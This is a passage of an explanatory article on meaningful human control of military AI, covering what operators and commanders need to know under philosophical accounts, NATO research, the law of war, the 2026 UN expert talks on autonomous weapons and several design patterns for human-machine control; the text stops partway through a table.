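# Operator awareness and meaningful human control of military AI

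## What meaningful human control is and why it depends on knowledge

Meaningful human control is a standard for weapons and other military systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). People have meaningful control over such a system when they can make informed choices in time to influence its effects, and when others can fairly hold them responsible for those effects. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, and since 2013 it has spread into diplomacy, philosophy and military research.

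An invented example in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* shows why the choices have to be informed. The guidelines come from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that works for limits on military robots. In the example, an observer sees a man firing a rifle and takes him for a hostile fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting a wolf that hunts his goats. Suppose the observer is instead at a screen on which software has marked the man as a target, with working fire and cancel buttons. She still makes the decision, but she believes she is deciding whether to kill a fighter when she is actually deciding whether to kill a goatherd, and neither button helps her discover the mistake.

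The software in this version of the story is a decision-support system, which gathers, ranks or recommends information or actions while a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The main difference is when people need the relevant knowledge. With decision support, the operator can, at least in principle, look again before firing. With an autonomous weapon, nobody may be looking at the goatherd when the weapon fires, so somebody has to think about armed goatherds before releasing it over that valley. The operator is the person who instructs, activates, supervises or stops the system. The commander, who authorises its use, may need to know quite different things.

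### From a campaign phrase to a theory

*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British NGO Article 36, was a reply to the UK government, whose ministers had promised parliament that weapon systems would always stay under human control. Yet in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and could be entirely legal. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. An unqualified promise of "human control" therefore rules out almost nothing.

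The NGO listed what it thought "meaningful" required. An operator has to start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for the outcome. The longest requirement is that the operator and the planners know the context of the target area, why a person or system has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both immediately and in the longer term. Article 36 also looked at automatic weapons already in service, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. The usual argument that these weapons are lawful rests on the operator understanding how the sensor works and controlling where and for how long it is switched on. So knowledge is part of control even with these fairly simple machines. Two years later, in a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015)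 said that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

Article 36 asked for control over *individual attacks*, reasoning that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about target, context and effects. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that people soon began to use the phrase "meaningful human control" without that qualifier. Some meant control over weapon systems, others control over a weapon's critical functions, and others control over each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The scope of a ban on those weapons would therefore depend on a term with no agreed definition.

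### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), tries to define the concept. It begins with an example from earlier writers on autonomous weapons, in which a person pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. This person is "in the loop", and the weapon would not fire without him, but he has too little information and too few options to influence the process.

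Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account of meaningful human control on work in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons in a reasonable range of circumstances and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its software and its interface as part of the mechanism through which people decide. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into two necessary conditions of meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

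Tracking means that the system's behaviour varies with the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare it to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature and stays put when only the humidity changes. The 2018 paper gives a stricter version, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that children are present at the target, and M the system an officer uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

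- If P were false, M would not indicate that children are present.
- If P were true, M would indicate that children are present.

Both statements concern what would happen in situations that may never have come up, so a good record is not enough. The philosophers cite an image classifier that seemed to sort huskies from wolves without fault but was actually detecting snow in the background, so it labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon has to track both the facts on the ground and the reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed.

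The people whose reasons a system tracks need not be its operators. They can be legislators or the system's designers, and their reasons can be bad. On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage is in control of it and culpable. Meaningful human control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for an attack, whether or not the attack is right.

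Tracing is the condition that directly involves knowledge. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to anything at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that we must be able to trace what a system does back to at least one human involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

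A signature on an order is enough to give a court someone to name, but meaningful human control also requires understanding, because the mechanism must be one's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they knew it was random when they chose to rely on it. A commander who releases a weapon under a false idea of what it will recognise as a target has not accepted its workings in that way, because she believed it worked better than it does.

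One person must also have both the technical and the moral understanding. In a hypothetical case the philosophers describe, the programmers know exactly how limited the machine is but feel no responsibility for its use, since that is the commanders' job. The commanders accept this responsibility but overrate the machine because they lack training or experience with it. The weapon is therefore outside meaningful human control, even though all the necessary knowledge exists somewhere in the organisation and nobody means any harm.

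This puts the account between two camps. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that a weapon can be under control with no operator at the moment of engagement, provided the commander followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before releasing it. The Delft authors side with Roorda that control can come earlier and from further away. They part from him over whether existing procedures are enough, and they quote a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon:

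- its range, accuracy and explosive power compared with a human-operated weapon, and whether civilians may be in the area
- whether it can comply with the law in this particular battlespace
- whether the mission may call for closer human supervision
- whether anyone could deactivate it at once
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well trained its operators are

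An official procedure can order a general to assess all this without making her able to, so the objection to Roorda seems right. But the account has its own weakness in the phrase "in a position to understand", which, read loosely, covers a commander who had the manual and never opened it. Having the manual may be enough to blame her afterwards, but it would not have helped the goatherd. The account plainly requires more, since it says that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes in the first place, and a commander can only do that with the understanding she actually has.

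### The NATO description and its six dimensions

Military researchers have looked for a description of human control that they could write into a specification. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, reports several years of work by NATO research groups. Both work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, though their paper does not speak for the ministry. Under the groups' working description, humans have control when they can make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence AI-based systems and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or future. Boardman and Butcher had earlier divided human control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree.

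| Dimension | What it asks | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the user choose from all the possible courses of action? | Power |
| Ability to affect the system | Can the user change its behaviour, either live or by setting limits beforehand? | Power |
| Time | Can the user take in the information, decide and act before it is too late? | Time |
| Situation understanding | Does the user grasp what is going on accurately enough to make an informed choice? | Knowledge |
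| System understanding | Does the user understand the system's state, the quality of its information and the grounds for its recommendations? | Knowledge |
| Prediction | Can the user foresee how the system will behave in different circumstances, and how the environment will affect it? | Knowledge |

The last column is not part of the NATO scheme, but the dimensions are not hard to sort, and half of them concern what the human knows. The observer in the ICRAC example has freedom of choice and a working cancel button. Even if she also had hours to decide, the wrong man would die because she fails on one dimension, situation understanding.

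The time dimension also partly concerns knowledge, because operators need most of that time to find things out. The NATO group's sample requirement on time, drafted for engineers, calls for enough time to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict the system's behaviour, decide, and then act. Another sample requirement, on situation understanding, calls for people to get the information they need to understand the likely situation in which the system will later act without supervision. This matters wherever live supervision is impossible, for example because the enemy jams communications or because a defensive weapon has to react faster than a person can. The five patterns of control described in a later section differ largely in how much they depend on this kind of knowledge.

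The sample requirements give no numbers. They ask for "[sufficient time]" and "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding, and each project has to replace the bracketed terms with its own figures and devise its own acceptance test. This is reasonable, since a point-defence gun and a targeting database are unlikely to need the same figures, but two armed forces could adopt identical wording and end up with very different amounts of control.

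### Why knowledge is not enough

Knowledge could be perfect and control still absent. Suppose the observer sees the goats and the wolf, and the cancel button is broken. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this a pseudo-option: the person only seems able to influence the system. They wrote about civilian AI and the European Union's AI Act, and about oversight, a word that Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn is often conflated with control. The overlap is large here, because Sterz and colleagues mean supervision by a person who typically has the authority to influence the system or its effects. Such a person is effective, they argue, if and only if four conditions hold:

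- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

The knowledge dimensions of the NATO scheme fit under epistemic access, while freedom of choice and ability to affect the system fit under causal power. Time affects both, because a few seconds' warning may be too short to understand anything and, in extreme cases, too short to reach the button. Self-control and fitting intentions have no counterpart among the six dimensions, which describe what the system and the setting give to the human and largely take the human's own condition for granted. A supervisor whose shift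 is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander has lost self-control in this sense, even with good training and a good display. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who loses any one of them is no longer responsible for preventing the harm, even if it is formally their job.

There is some evidence that people with less power over an outcome also feel they know less. In an oversight experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports do not prove that the participants knew less. But they bear on the moral half of tracing, which requires someone who recognises the outcome as theirs, because an operator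 with no real options may stop seeing it that way.

Nominal control is a human role that exists on paper but lacks the time, knowledge or power to change the outcome. Boardman and McNeish report that the term has come up in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, for cases where a designer or an armed force includes a human mainly to satisfy a policy. They connect it with M. Elish's term "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, a person in a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame for a system they could not really influence. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would forbid this arrangement, because their rule is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Nominal and meaningful control look the same on an organisation chart, since both place an operator between the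 software and the weapon. If the goatherd dies, the log will record that the operator pressed the button, but probably not whether she could have known about the goats.

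## What the law of war and ethics require the operator to know

Whether the operator could have known about the goats matters a great deal in law. Three rules of the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to every attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Most of the detail is in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Neither article lists what an attacker must know, but it is fairly easy to work out which facts an attacker needs to apply the rules.

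### The facts behind each rule

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, but only for as long as they do so. The attacker therefore needs to know what a person is doing now as well as who he is. A man with a rifle could be a soldier, a villager who joined the fighting that morning, or a goatherd. The attacker also needs to know how a building is being used, since a school can become a military objective when troops move in and stop being one when they leave. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also prohibits attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects he cannot limit as the law requires. To comply, somebody has to know how accurately the weapon can be directed and what effects it will have.

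Proportionality requires the attacker to forecast both civilian harm and military advantage. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". To forecast the harm, the attacker needs to know how many civilians are within reach of the explosion and what the weapon does in such surroundings. The expected advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is driving towards it and almost none once the column has turned back, and an operator who sees only the bridge on camera cannot tell which is the case.

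The rules on precautions govern how the attacker obtains this knowledge and acts on it. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

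| Rule | Facts about the target and its surroundings | Facts about the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Who or what the target is; whether a person is fighting, has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight | Whether it can hit this target and not others; what it mistakes for a target |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are within reach; what the target's loss would be worth at this point in the operation | Its blast, its fragments and how often it misses in such a place |
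| Precautions | What further checks are possible; whether anything has changed since the last check | Whether another weapon would do less harm; whether anyone can still stop this one |

An attacker using a rifle or a guided bomb has one target in mind and can try to fill in the middle column for it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the user of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. She has to fill in the column for every strike the weapon might plausibly make.

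The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol. States generally accept the three basic rules as customary law, which binds everyone, but they disagree about how much of the detail in the two articles is also customary law.

### Information reasonably available at the time

A commander is never certain of all these facts, and the law does not require her to be. Lawyers assess her decision only by the information reasonably available to her at the time. Government experts discussed this standard in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026, when they met to settle the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In the machine-made transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed an American proposal to write the standard into the text, so that people would weigh the circumstances in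 good faith on the information they reasonably had. Singapore's delegate made a similar point about assessing weapons. He said the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction, so a state may assess a weapon by the effects of its normal or expected use.

Judging a commander on the information reasonably available to her protects her if she checked properly and was still wrong. It protects her much less if she did not check, because that information includes what she could have found out, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target. She has a poor excuse for not knowing that a weapon confuses herders with fighters if a test report describes the problem and she never asked for it.

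Unlike an observer on the spot, who can look around for goats, an operator at a screen can only look where the camera points. If she cannot move the camera, information about any goats outside its view is not reasonably available to her, and she has probably broken no rule by missing them. An armed force could therefore make its operators nearly blameless by showing them less. Article 57 also covers the people who planned the attack and gave her that screen, so the duty to verify remains, but it then rests on people who will not be watching when the weapon fires.

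### Kwik's five elements

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, connects this knowledge to the other parts of control. Kwik looks for common ground among earlier accounts and combines them in a framework of five elements: awareness, weaponeering, context control, prediction and accountability. Weaponeering means choosing a weapon and its settings to produce a particular effect on a particular target. Context control means restricting the circumstances in which the weapon operates.

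The elements build on one another, starting with awareness. Suppose a commander wants to release an autonomous weapon over a valley where people herd goats. She learns that the herders carry rifles and that the weapon's software treats a rifle as a sign of a fighter (awareness). She can then choose a weapon that attacks only armoured vehicles (weaponeering), or keep the one she has and release it on the far side of the ridge, where nobody grazes animals (context control). Because she knows the weapon and has narrowed the circumstances, she can say with some confidence what it will hit (prediction). Others can fairly hold her responsible for the result because she could foresee it (accountability).

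Kwik's framework treats prediction as a product of awareness and context control. This seems more accurate than the NATO scheme, which lists prediction beside the two kinds of understanding, as if a designer could improve one without changing the others. A commander who knows neither the terrain nor the weapon will not be able to predict much, however good her forecasting software is.

Kwik describes three ways in which awareness fails, and each could kill the goatherd:

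- Ignorance of the system: the operator does not know that the software reads a rifle as a sign of a fighter, perhaps because her training was poor.
- Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence: she has learned about this flaw, but the software is usually right, so she does not look for goats.
- Lack of situational awareness: she understands the software well and has no idea that herders in this valley carry rifles.

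Better training might fix the first of these problems but would do little for the third, which requires a local informant or a wider camera view.

War crimes generally require knowledge or intent. Kwik quotes a warning that the people who programmed or deployed an autonomous weapon may have had neither, because the machine chose the target. A prosecutor could then fail to convict anyone because nobody knew enough, which gives armed forces a reason to remain ignorant. Knowledge requirements that apply before the attack, such as mandatory training or a documented check of the target area, would weaken ignorance as an excuse.

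### Moral awareness

A commander can have every fact in the table and still fail to notice a moral reason to stop. The American psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: noticing that a situation raises a moral question, judging what would be right, wanting to do it, and carrying it through. The first is moral awareness, which Rest usually called moral sensitivity. It means recognising which actions are open to you, who each would affect, and how. This takes some imagination, because the people affected may be out of sight and the action that would spare them may not be among the options on the screen.

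Moral awareness requires more than the legal facts. Legal proportionality weighs civilian death, injury and damage to property. It does not plainly cover villagers who are too afraid of drones to go to their well, or children who depend on a goatherd who is killed or injured. It also does not count harm to lawful targets. A sixteen-year-old conscript carrying water to a gun crew may be a lawful target. A commander who sees him only as a combatant has the legally relevant fact, but she may never consider whether she could take the gun position an hour later without killing him. Moral awareness is not always a reason to hold fire, because the soldiers whom the gun is shelling also matter, and they may not survive the delay.

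Legal and moral knowledge also differ in how they arise. Legal facts are answers to questions that someone has already asked, so an engineer can give each one a field on a display, but moral awareness includes noticing questions that the display has no field for. An operator who reads "civilians within 100 metres: 0" may stop looking because she already has an answer.

The law also takes ethics into account. The *Martens clause*, a long-standing provision in treaties on war, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. An early draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) called for due regard for ethical considerations as part of the human assessment of a weapon's effects. Israel's delegate later objected that this passage mixed too many ideas and wanted it shortened. Moral awareness is only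 Rest's first component, however, and an operator who sees exactly who will suffer may still reason badly, or do as she is told anyway.

### What the directive, the Red Cross and the UN text require

In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Lena Trabucco notes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the directive uses "appropriate human judgment" in place of meaningful human control. The 2023 version requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of judgment over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, and operators must be trained in what the system can do. These provisions mostly concern understanding of the system, and the department can meet them long before a battle. The requirement to know about the particular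 place where a weapon is used comes from the general duty to obey the law of war.

At the September talks, the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross said, according to the United Nations transcript, that the law does not necessarily demand direct human control of a weapon, but does require users to be able to "anticipate, direct and limit" its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The Red Cross also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a school is a military objective only while it is used as one, and the troops inside may have left by the time the weapon arrives. The restriction reduces what the user has to know, because the target's classification stays correct for longer. The organisation's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people has a similar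 effect. A machine would never have to judge what a person is doing at that moment, which is the hardest question under distinction, and such a weapon could not be used to target the goatherd.

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states agreed on the elements on the night of 4 September 2026 (Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). In the paragraph on understanding, the December 2025 draft had asked states to ensure that a system's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a change that would have states ensure instead that the system *can be* understood. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure (United Nations transcript,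 morning of 3 September 2026).

The change in wording is small, but the second version requires only that people can understand a weapon, not that they do, and whether they can depends largely on the weapon and its documents. It therefore has the same weakness as the Delft philosophers' phrase "in a position to understand", since an unread manual would satisfy it. The draft that delegates had discussed the day before also called for guidance, training and instructions for operators and the chain of command, which would partly address this weakness. Delegations kept working on the text until the night of its adoption, so the final wording may differ from the chair's draft.

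### Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable

The sharpest dispute about knowledge that week was over four adjectives. At the start of September the draft described the systems as reliable, predictable, traceable and explainable. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions for the corresponding nouns, which the United Nations transcript of 3 September records:

- reliability: the probability that the system functions correctly
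- predictability: being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions
- traceability: recording its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them
- explainability: understanding those inputs, outputs and behaviour

Mexico's delegate called the terms a foundation for meaningful human control. Ukraine's delegate said the requirement was common sense, since any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system. The British delegate thought "traceable" could mislead. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, she said people might take it to mean tracing an attack back to an accountable person, while engineers use it to mean reconstructing a system's data and decision logic. She would have kept only "explainable" in that sentence, and specified that the system should be explainable to the people who make decisions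 about developing and using it.

The chair's draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" and kept the other three. That afternoon the American delegate said he would prefer to delete the whole subparagraph but would work on its concepts if the text tied them more closely to compliance with the law of war. Israel's delegate supported deletion because nobody could say what standard the words set. Türkiye's delegate said that neither a learning system nor a human operator can guarantee predictability, so she asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the subparagraph, and several regretted the loss of "explainable". The chair set the subparagraph aside for more work.

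The two sides were closer than this makes them sound, because Pakistan's delegate readily accepted that absolute predictability was impossible and was open to a qualifier. The Americans and Israelis had a fair point that the words lack a settled legal meaning. But the Swiss delegate asked how anyone can comply with the law without being able to anticipate a system's effects, for instance to estimate collateral damage. That seems unanswerable, since proportionality is a comparison of forecasts. The other terms matter less at the moment of release. Traceability mainly helps investigators afterwards. An explanation of why a weapon picked a target comes too late if nobody was supervising it, though it could matter a lot to an operator who is deciding whether to accept a target from decision-support software. (A later section covers how such explanations work.)

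Hours before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing law, according to the United Nations transcript. She added that they did not mean constant, direct human control. In Türkiye's view, the text adds nothing that could bind a state further. The Red Cross had also said that control over effects was no new rule, but it concluded that states were already bound to be able to anticipate what their weapons will do.

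The Convention's review conference received the elements in November 2026 and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group may also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol, Anews reported. A majority of states wanted binding rules, and the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Until the two years are over, what an operator must know depends on the existing law of war and her own government's policy.

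### Is the operator the wrong person to ask?

Trabucco thinks much of this debate focuses on the wrong person. Her article opens with a near-future scenario in which a Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission from its operators to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left and no answer, the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

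Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether this operator had meaningful control. Developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour. A campaign planner decided to use it in this region and authorised it to strike in remote areas. Somebody also chose how to present the data, and an operator may react differently to "95 per cent likely to be an enemy" than to "a one in twenty chance of killing civilians". People exercise judgment at each of these stages, and the operator, who may be overloaded at times and bored at others, is often badly placed to add much at the end. Trabucco wants experts to examine each stage, though she does not claim that all the stages add up to meaningful control.

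States have made similar arguments. In the debate on human control, the British delegate warned against focusing on a single point in the lifecycle, and Israel's delegate wanted the text to count measures that people take before use. The Israeli delegate went further, saying that the law does not require a human determination for each use and that the text should be about lawful results rather than the process that leads to them.

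The lifecycle argument is right about blame. Nobody should expect a person to establish in fifteen seconds who is near a moving vehicle, and an inquiry that examined only the operator's conduct would make her a moral crumple zone. The argument is weaker on knowledge, because some of the necessary facts do not exist earlier. Engineers and testers can fill in most of the weapon column in the table above months ahead, but much of the middle column cannot be filled in that early. The developers of the drone could know its error rate, and the planner could know that few people live in the area, but neither could know that six noncombatants would be within reach of the explosion that afternoon.

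Norway's delegate made this reply on legal grounds. He accepted that a judgment before activation is sometimes enough. But constant care under Article 57, he said, requires people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, so a rule that always accepted the earlier judgment would fall short of the law. Pakistan's delegate added that diligence differs from capacity, since a commander may take great care before the release and have no means of acting on what happens later. Article 57 is also a partial answer to the Israeli point, at least for parties to the Protocol, because the duties to verify a target and to call off a mistaken attack concern process.

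Singapore's delegate raised the strongest objection to this view. An air-defence system has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a human to intervene usefully. Norway replied that its wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply judgment to the system whenever the law calls for it. For air defence over open water, the relevant circumstances may not change between activation and firing, in which case the earlier judgment still holds. Trabucco mentions the sea, deserts and forests as places where autonomous weapons pose less risk to civilians. In a town, circumstances change by the minute, and a commander who cannot keep up with them has to use a different weapon or restrict this one tightly enough that the changes no longer matter.

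The drone in the scenario operated between these extremes, in an empty area a few seconds' drive from houses. The operator did not have the facts she needed, and it is quite possible that nobody could have got them to her in time. But somebody had decided during design or planning that the drone would attack if she did not answer. With the opposite default, the enemy vehicle would have got away. To choose between these defaults, designers or planners only needed to know that an operator with fifteen seconds might not find out who was near the vehicle.

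## Five patterns of control and the awareness each one demands

The operator in Trabucco's scenario had fifteen seconds to stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead. In the usual vocabulary, she was "on the loop". The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person *in* the loop authorises each stage, while a person *on* the loop watches and can step in. DiNapoli (2026) argues against this vocabulary in *The End of the Loop*, which quotes a standard definition of weapons with the human *out* of the loop as those that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". *Principles into Practice*, a guide for military users, adds a person *over* the loop, who has strategic oversight but no detailed control.

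These terms specify whether the machine has to wait for the human, but not what the human needs to know. The observer at the screen who approves an attack on the goatherd is in the loop, but she lacks the "cognitive clarity or awareness" that *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) requires for human control. Boardman and McNeish think the loop is a clear idea but an oversimplification. They cite Umbrello's argument that an operator on the loop may not understand why the system behaves as it does. "Out of the loop" is also very broad, covering both a weapon confined to forty minutes over an empty stretch of sea and one that is not confined at all.

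### Levels of automation

In the late 1970s the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described a finer scale of ten levels of automation, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Around the middle, the computer suggests one option and either waits for the human to approve it or allows a limited time for a veto before carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied levels separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A targeting system could, for example, find and rank vehicles automatically while a person still chooses one and fires.

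This model helps a designer more than the loop does, because she can automate the search for targets without automating firing. But it includes awareness only as something to check after choosing a level of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge each level by its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. This will show a designer if awareness drops, but she still has to work out what the operator should be aware of.

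She also cannot infer the operator's awareness from the level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. When the system chose between the options, people had less work and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Automating the execution helped most while the automation worked, but people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered worse when it failed. In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems.

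### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey brought this research into the weapons debate with *Staying in the loop* (2016). His later guidelines for ICRAC, which he chaired, set out five levels of control with a verdict on each:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a human chooses among them. Sharkey could accept this if the human really does deliberate. He worries about ranked lists, since people tend to take the top item.
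3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it. He rejects this because of automation bias.
4. A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it. He rejects this because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, and the time pressure leaves no room for doubt.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement. He rejects this as well.

Trabucco's operator is at level 4 and the observer at the screen is at level 3. For level 3, Sharkey relies on an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

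Sharkey says the commander or operator should have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when the attack starts, and should be able to notice anything that has changed since the planning. He describes this awareness as though it came with level 1, but his own goatherd example suggests otherwise. The division of labour there is that of level 1, since no program selects the target, yet the observer still mistakes a herder for a fighter. Sharkey also requires the awareness at the moment of attack, so his only guidance for a commander who has to think ahead, because nobody will be watching later, is that she should not use the weapon.

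### Dividing up the moral work

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the country's defence ministry, start from the task instead of the machine. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, they define a moral decision as one that affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. They hold that under meaningful human control, humans make all of these decisions, though a machine may carry out one that a human has already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship chosen by the crew that fired it. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and they leave such cases to expert judgment.

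Their chapter presents ten "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Several of them differ mainly in when the human does the moral part. Suppose a surveillance drone may come across civilians, whose privacy it would invade by flying low:

- The drone flies by itself while a human watches, and the human takes over when civilians appear.
- Before the flight, a human forbids the drone to fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys.
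- A human sets limits beforehand and also keeps control until the last moment.
- The drone has a computational model of morality and picks its own altitude. In a milder version, it only recognises that the situation is morally sensitive and leaves the decision to a human.

In the first arrangement, the human has current information but may have no time to think about it. In the second, she has plenty of time, but the earlier she decides, the less she knows about the actual situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues think it is usually best for humans to make moral decisions as early as possible and keep real-time control for last-minute changes.

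The researchers also had eight soldiers work with unarmed, dog-shaped robots in virtual reality, walking on a treadmill through a simulated mission after an explosion in a block of flats. Several said that control was important but should not require them to approve many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The impressions of eight people in an early simulation are weak evidence, but they point to a difficulty for designers, because the soldiers wanted to know more about what the robots were doing while approving fewer of their actions. The researchers suggested more prior control to reduce the workload, but this would do little to help soldiers know what an out-of-sight robot was doing.

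### The five patterns

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, link the way people control a machine to the knowledge they need. They describe control along three dimensions with three options each:

- **What people control:** the machine's actions, its goals, or the joint activity of humans and machines.
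- **When they control it:** in real time, beforehand, or intermittently during the task.
- **Who controls it:** one human, several humans, or humans and machines together.

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and many of the others are in use too. In a car with lane assist, the driver and the machine control the car's actions together in real time, since both steer. A person who sets waypoints for a ship controls its goals, alone and in real time. The paper develops five combinations and numbers them by complexity.

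| Pattern | What | When | Who | Awareness required | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | Actions | Real time | One human | Situation awareness: what is happening now | A reliable link; events slow enough for a human |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | Actions | Real time | Several humans | Distributed situation awareness: complete across the crew, partial in each member | As for pattern 1, plus good communication within the crew |
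| 3. Prior control | Actions | Beforehand | One human | Anticipatory awareness: what the machine may meet and what would matter morally | Precise instructions; a predictable environment |
| 4. Goal-based control | Goals | Beforehand | One human | Anticipatory awareness, plus system understanding: how the machine turns goals into actions | AI that can plan; explainable AI |
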